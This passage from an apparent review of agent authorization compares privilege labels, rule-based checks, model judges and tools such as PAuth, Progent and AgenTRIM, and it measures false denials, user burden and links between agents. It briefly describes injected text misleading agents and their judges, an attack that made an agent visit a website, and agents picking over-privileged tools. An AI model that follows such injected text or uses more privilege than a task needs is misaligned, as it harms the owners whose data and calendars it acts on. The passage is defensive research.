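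In October, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried a simpler method on the same tasks, adding a label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. These labels cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels in the same format giving response times did not. With privilege labels alone, however, most of the eight models mainly put off using the powerful tool until they had tried each ordinary one once. Yang and colleagues' measure does not count these late choices, even though a second attempt at an ordinary tool would have succeeded.

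Parkinson and colleagues therefore also counted the tasks that agents finished without any powerful tool. Adding both labels and an instruction raised this share on seven of the eight models. The best result was a rise from 18.8% to 51.1%, which still left almost half the tasks either unfinished or finished with a powerful tool. The labels also have to come from someone the platform trusts, since a malicious developer could label an administrator's tool as harmless.

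### Who decides whether a call fits the task?

A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and persuasive text can't change it. It works well once the platform has identified which meeting the owner meant, but the phrase "my Tuesday meeting" doesn't contain an event ID. PAuth uses a model to interpret the phrase once, before the model has access to any outside text, and ordinary code makes every later comparison. If the model misreads the task, the code will enforce that misreading.

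The user knows which meeting the request was about and could quickly answer a question such as "Move the budget review to Wednesday at ten?" Longer tasks are harder to supervise this way because approving every call would mean checking intermediate values that the user never mentioned, such as the balance that Citi returned. In AuthBench, 44 of the 100 tasks take at least three tool calls, and 26 take at least five. Sharma and colleagues expect people to tire of approving calls and turn on automatic approval, which would remove the protection the prompts provide.

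The automatic approval modes of coding agents, which the AI Now Institute examined in July 2026, use a model to decide which calls can go ahead without the user's approval. AgenTRIM uses a judge in a similar way for high-risk calls. A model can use context that a rule lacks, for example to recognize that the owner meant the weekly team meeting and not lunch. But text that misleads the agent may also mislead the model checking its calls.

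These differences are a reason to have a model interpret the request before it reads anything except the owner's words, and then use a rule to hold the agent to that interpretation. The owner needs to be asked only about calls that fall outside it. PAuth and Progent both follow roughly this order, which works as long as the request contains enough information to interpret.

### Agents that cannot know what they will need

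People use agents partly to avoid working out every step themselves. If an owner asks an agent to "sort out my week", it only becomes clear along the way which meetings have to move, and an agent that must list its permissions first may be no more useful than a form. Developers seem to feel this conflict. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how they handle risk, found that their safeguards often limited the autonomy, tool use and open-ended goals that made their products agents.

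One reply is that the platform does not need the whole list at the start. AgenTRIM decides what to allow at each step, after the agent has seen earlier results, and Progent can tighten its policy as the agent learns more. For the owner's week, the agent could read the calendar first and then ask for permission to move three named meetings. But by then, text from strangers may have influenced the request, as it may with Progent's policy expansions.

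Permissions to read and to make changes can also have different limits. An agent usually explores by reading, and afterward it can often name the exact change it wants to make. Broad read access with narrow permission to make changes would suit the owner's week. The attack on AgenTRIM that asked the agent to visit a website shows the weakness of this approach, because reading can itself have effects, and private data can cause harm once the agent has it.

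Many requests are also less open-ended than the objection assumes. PAuth needed no extra question for 71 of AuthBench's 100 original tasks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark favours their method because most descriptions are clear and every necessary tool is available. An agent under Progent completed very few of *AgentDyn*'s more open-ended tasks.

The objection therefore holds only for some jobs. A platform can run "move my Tuesday meeting to Wednesday at ten" with permission to make a single change. For "sort out my week", it can block the agent from sharing or deleting anything and have it propose all its moves in one list for the owner to approve. The owner loses some convenience, but that is easier to accept than finding out afterward that the agent moved or deleted meetings it wrongly treated as unimportant.

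### What the tests do not measure

A platform that narrows permissions will sometimes refuse a call that the task needs. The rate of these false denials is the number of necessary calls refused divided by the total number of necessary calls. AgenTRIM's published results instead give the share of tasks completed. That share doesn't count refusals the agent recovered from, and it doesn't separate failures caused by refusals from those that would have happened anyway.

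User burden is just as hard to judge from these results. PAuth's test counts the tasks that ran without a question, but no users took part. A fuller test would count the questions per task, time the answers and record how often people approved a call they should have refused. Without that last number, nobody can say how many of the 634 wrong calls users would have approved in haste.

Tests of single calls also miss what permitted calls can do together. An agent allowed to move one meeting per request could still clear a week's calendar through a series of requests that each look reasonable. Surapani and colleagues describe limiting such cumulative effects as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

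Several agents can also combine their permissions. If one household agent can write to the calendar and another reads it to decide when to unlock the door for the cleaner, the first agent can influence when the door unlocks, even though neither permission looks alarming. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes looking for such links by drawing a graph of all the agents in an organization. The graph connects two agents if they can exchange messages or if one can write something the other reads, provided their permissions are far enough apart to matter.

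Parisel measures that distance on a tree of the organization's resources:

- distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F ranges from 1 to 2 depending on how sensitive they are. With F at 1, two resources that share only the organization have D = 0 and a distance of 0.5. If they share a department one level down, the distance is 0.125. The organization chooses how large a distance must be to deserve attention. The graph shows where one agent could influence another, not whether it ever has, so someone still has to inspect each link and decide, for example, whether the calendar agent should be able to affect the door.
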